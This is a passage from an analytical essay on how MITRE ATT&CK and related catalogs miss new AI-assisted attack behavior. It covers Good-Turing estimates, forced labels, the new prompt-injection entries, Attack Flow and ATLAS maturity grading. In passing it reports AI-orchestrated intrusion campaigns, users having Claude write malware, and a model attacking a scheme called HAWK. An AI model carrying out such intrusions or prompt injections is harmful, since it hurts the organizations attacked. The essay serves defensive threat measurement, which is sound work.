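MITRE's Sightings project is the largest of these records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense and partners including Fortinet, JP Morgan Chase and Verizon analyzed more than a million security events from 26 months to help defenders concentrate on the techniques attackers use most. The project's data format requires an ATT&CK technique for every event, so the data can't include events that fit no technique. This requirement is sensible for ranking known techniques, but it prevents the project from measuring how much the catalog leaves out.

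Software generated most of the events, and nobody checked them by hand. When a detection rule written for a known technique fires, it labels the event with that technique. If an attacker does something no vendor has written a rule for, there may be no event. The center warns that changes over time may reflect what defenders have learned to detect rather than what attackers do. Donohue makes a similar point about visibility to explain why attackers seem to change more than they do, but the same effect can also make them seem to change less.

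The labels also vary with the analyst. In the center's example, an attacker uses a valid account and the Windows tool PowerShell to run a program. One analyst may label this as the use of PowerShell and another as the use of a valid account. Both labels are reasonable, so neither analyst has much reason to ask whether a label missing from the catalog would be better.

Reports of AI attacks are also biased toward those that are easy to detect. The NCSC says the frameworks it has seen are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may not be. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) similarly describes attackers who give up stealth for speed. An attacker who used AI slowly and quietly would be less likely to appear in the NCSC's reports, and would have more reason to develop a method that no detection rule covers.

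Anthropic doesn't depend on detection rules, since it can read what its users ask Claude to do. But all 13,873 of its observations fitted ATT&CK, and its method made that likely, because behavior that didn't look like a technique could drop out when the team chose the accounts or picked techniques out of its summaries of them. Guru and colleagues mention patterns of misuse in the activity they studied that "don't map cleanly" to ATT&CK, such as an AI deciding for itself where to go next in a network, yet they recorded no unmapped observations.

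The next version of ATT&CK can be used to check that zero. Anthropic used version 18, and version 19 added an entry for attackers who use public AI services to research their targets. All 832 actors were using an AI service, and as a group they used it for every tactic, including reconnaissance. The data therefore very probably include this behavior, and the team must have put it under an older label, such as Search Open Websites/Domains. If so, the fact that everything fitted is poor evidence that the catalog was complete, because the labels are flexible enough to cover behavior that MITRE soon decided needed its own entry.

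### The Good-Turing estimate

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a kind nobody has seen before is roughly

*N*₁ / *N*

where *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *N* is the total number of observations. If 12 kinds of attack behavior appear only once in 1,000 observations, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

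This is because, if any one of the 1,000 observations is set aside, the other 999 include the same kind of behavior unless that kind appears only once. Only 12 observations, or 1.2%, are the sole example of their kind, so the next observation should have about a 1.2% chance of showing a new kind of behavior.

The algebra gives the same answer. Suppose each observation has probability *pᵢ* of being kind *i*. After *N* observations, the expected chance that the next one is of an unseen kind is Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ *Npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by *N* gives the first, except that the exponent is *N* − 1 instead of *N*, which makes little difference in a large sample.

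The estimate is imprecise when *N*₁ is small. A count of 12 has a 95% interval from about 6 to 21, so the chance of a surprise could be from 0.6% to 2.1%. That range would still be useful for judging how much the catalog leaves out, if security data met the two conditions the estimate relies on.

The first condition is that analysts recognize a new kind of attack behavior when they see it. The table shows how the invented example changes when they don't.

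| How analysts label the same 1,000 observations | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each distinct technique gets its own label | 12 | 1.2% |
| They put 9 of the 12 under the nearest common label | 3 | 0.3% |
| They put all 12 under common labels | 0 | 0% |
| Each distinct piece of malware gets its own label | 800 | 80% |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it hard to sort malware into families. Most observations could therefore be new when counted by malware, even though the attacks might use no new techniques.

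If the only labels available are ATT&CK entries, the estimate is the chance that the next observation belongs to an entry that nobody in the sample has used yet. It can't measure the chance of behavior outside the catalog, because no label exists for it.

The second condition is that the next observation comes from the same mix of attackers as the earlier ones. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 observations come from people running one popular AI framework, which repeats the same few techniques. All 12 rare kinds come from the other 100 observations. The estimate for the attackers behind those 100 is 12/100, or 12%. If they make up half of next year's observations, the overall chance of a new kind is about 6%, five times the original estimate.

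The mix of attackers does change this quickly. Martin reports that one framework, Artex, was getting most of the attention in November, and the NCSC expects such tools to "come and go". The observations aren't independent either, since one framework can generate thousands of them from a single design. Attackers may also switch to a new method because defenders have learned the old ones, which doesn't happen with animal species or words, the usual subjects of Good-Turing estimates.

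### A test for forced labels

Testers can measure how often analysts force new behavior into old labels. They would hide some ATT&CK entries, let analysts mark an observation as "fits nothing", and count how often analysts choose that option for behavior that belongs to the hidden entries.

Suppose the hidden entries account for 500 observations. The analysts mark 50 of these as fitting nothing and put the other 450 under other labels, so they catch 10% of the behavior missing from their list. If the same analysts mark 3 of 1,000 new observations as fitting nothing, the true number that fit nothing is probably closer to 30, or 3%, assuming the 3 aren't mistakes.

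The same correction applies to Anthropic's count of zero. When something never appears in *N* independent observations, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*N*. For 13,873 observations, that is 0.02% if Anthropic's method catches all missing behavior, and 0.2% if it catches only 10%. If it catches none, the count would be zero whatever the true rate, so there is no upper limit. The observations also come from only 832 accounts, and they aren't fully independent because one attacker's techniques tend to go together. Counting accounts instead raises the limits to 0.36% with full detection and 3.6% with 10% detection.

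Hidden entries are an imperfect substitute for new ones. Many resemble entries still in the catalog, which makes them easy to mislabel, and an analyst may remember an entry that has been removed. The test would still take little work, since the data already exist, and it would measure how often analysts force behavior into a label that doesn't fit.

### The AI entries in versions 19 and 20

MITRE has started to add AI to the catalog. The table lists the main additions, taken from MITRE's release notes, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&amp;CK Changelog* and Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&amp;CK Matrix*.

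| Version | Addition | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (April 2026) | Query Public AI Services | Attackers use an AI service to research targets |
| 19 | Generate Content, with two sub-techniques | Attackers produce text, audio, images or video for fraud and deception |
| 19 | Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign | GTG-1002's attacks on about 30 organizations |
| 20 (October 2026) | Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection | Attackers give harmful instructions to someone's AI system, either directly or through material it reads |
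| 20 | A campaign against Mexican government infrastructure | An AI-assisted breach, possibly connected with the one at the water utility |

These entries fill real gaps, but they arrive so late that the behavior is no longer new by the time a tester can add them to a suite. The description of Query Public AI Services cites a Microsoft report from February 2024, which MITRE's staff retrieved the following month. MITRE published the entry in April 2026, more than two years later. GTG-1002's campaign appeared in the catalog about five and a half months after Anthropic announced it.

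Prompt injection followed the usual path from a mention in another entry to techniques of its own. In version 19, MITRE's entry on invisible text characters said attackers may use them to hide prompt injections, among other things. Six months later, the catalog had two techniques for prompt injection.

Some entries don't separate AI attacks from ordinary ones. Generate Content applies whether attackers write a fake email themselves, pay someone else to write it or use AI. It excludes malicious code, which stays under Develop Capabilities. Anthropic's banned users most often used Claude to write malware, and an analyst would give that malware the same label as malware written by hand.

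None of this gives orchestration an identifier. Guru and colleagues were still pointing out this gap in June 2026, after version 19 came out. GTG-1002's orchestration is in the catalog, but only in the campaign's description (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&amp;CK Changelog*), so someone who counts identifiers won't see it.

Version 20 probably didn't add an entry for running a whole attack. Rees counts nine new techniques and sub-techniques. Five are the two prompt injection techniques, Anti-Automation Evasion and its two sub-techniques. Two more are sub-techniques of existing entries about preparing resources and disabling security tools. The remaining two belong to later tactics, from Credential Access to Impact. An entry for running a whole attack wouldn't fit well there, because orchestration serves every tactic.

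Anthropic was talking to MITRE in June about how to record such behavior, so MITRE may still add an identifier. That would help analysts find similar cases, but it would do little for prediction if testers kept counting entries. GTG-1002's count would rise from 30 to 31, which would still be similar to the counts of dozens of medium-risk actors. The new entry would also soon apply to most AI-assisted attackers, because anyone can now download an orchestration framework. To predict anything, testers would have to record how well the orchestration works, for example how often the system recovers from a failed step.

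According to Hermes Codex's *mitre attack v19 analysis*, MITRE believes AI changes the scale and tools of attacks but not attackers' goals. Even if MITRE is right, a catalog organized by goals and ways of reaching them can still lack a place to record scale.

The catalog's growth is also a poor measure of how much it had left out. The Enterprise catalog went from 697 entries in version 19 to 706 in version 20, a net increase of 1.3% in six months. Reorganizing entries can account for part of such a change, and unreported attacks don't add to the count.

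### Attack Flow

A list of techniques also leaves out how the steps of an attack connect. Attack Flow, another project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is a format for recording these connections. An analyst draws an attack as a diagram of actions, the conditions those actions need in order to work, and the accounts or machines involved. Arrows show which step leads to which, and "and" and "or" symbols show whether a step needs several earlier ones or any one of them. Both people and software can read the diagram.

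In the payroll attack, the flow would run from the fake invoice to the clerk's computer and then to the stolen login credentials. The next step would depend on whether those credentials belong to someone who is allowed to change the payroll database. If so, the intruder alters the balance. Otherwise, the flow could branch to another computer, where the intruder looks for better credentials. A plain list of the four techniques can't show this condition, although the whole attack depends on it.

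This clearly improves the description of an attack. An analyst can also include an action that has no ATT&CK identifier, so a new method doesn't have to be recorded as an existing technique. With this format, analysts can notice new combinations of familiar techniques, which are one kind of novelty that a coverage count can't show.

The value for prediction is less certain. With enough flows, researchers could estimate which step usually follows which, then test the estimates by hiding the second half of each new flow and trying to predict it. They would need a lot of data, because the 706 entries make about 498,000 ordered pairs. Even if each of Anthropic's 13,873 observations had been a different pair, they would have covered less than 3% of the total. Most pairs in a new attack would therefore be missing from the data, and most of this novelty would be trivial.

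A flow from an incident report also shows the route the attacker took, but reports seldom include the routes that failed or whether a person or an AI chose the next step. Testers keep complete logs of what a model tried, so they could draw a flow for each run and count how many different routes a model finds to the same goal. A model that reaches the payroll database by six routes should be hindered less when a defender closes one than a model that always takes the same route, and the tests with changed defenses could check this.

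### Technique maturity in ATLAS

MITRE's other relevant catalog is ATLAS, which lists attacks *on* AI systems, such as prompt injection. ATLAS does something that ATT&CK now avoids, and includes techniques that no real attacker is known to have used. Its users can filter them by maturity:

| Maturity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers have shown that the technique works in a research setting |
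| Demonstrated | A red team or similar group has made it work on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | A real attacker has used it |

ATT&CK's designers also graded their evidence, but ATLAS lets readers separate what attackers have done from what they might do next. This makes ATLAS the most useful of the three for prediction, at least in principle. It listed direct and indirect prompt injection well before ATT&CK did, so its readers would have had early warning of two of the new entries in ATT&CK version 20.

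One success doesn't show how good the warnings are, because a long enough list of possible attacks will include some that happen. Researchers could check this by taking all the techniques marked feasible in an old version of ATLAS and counting how many had been realized two years later. If 6 of 40 had been, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 29%. They should then compare this with the rate for demonstrated techniques. If demonstrated techniques aren't realized more often, the filter describes the existing evidence but doesn't predict which techniques will be realized.

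For attacks *by* AI, the maturity levels would be more useful in ATT&CK itself. ATT&CK could then have listed Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK as feasible in July 2026 instead of leaving it out. The entry would have counted as a failed prediction, because HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme and no attacker will ever get to use the attack. A low rate of realized techniques can therefore also mean that warnings prevented attacks.
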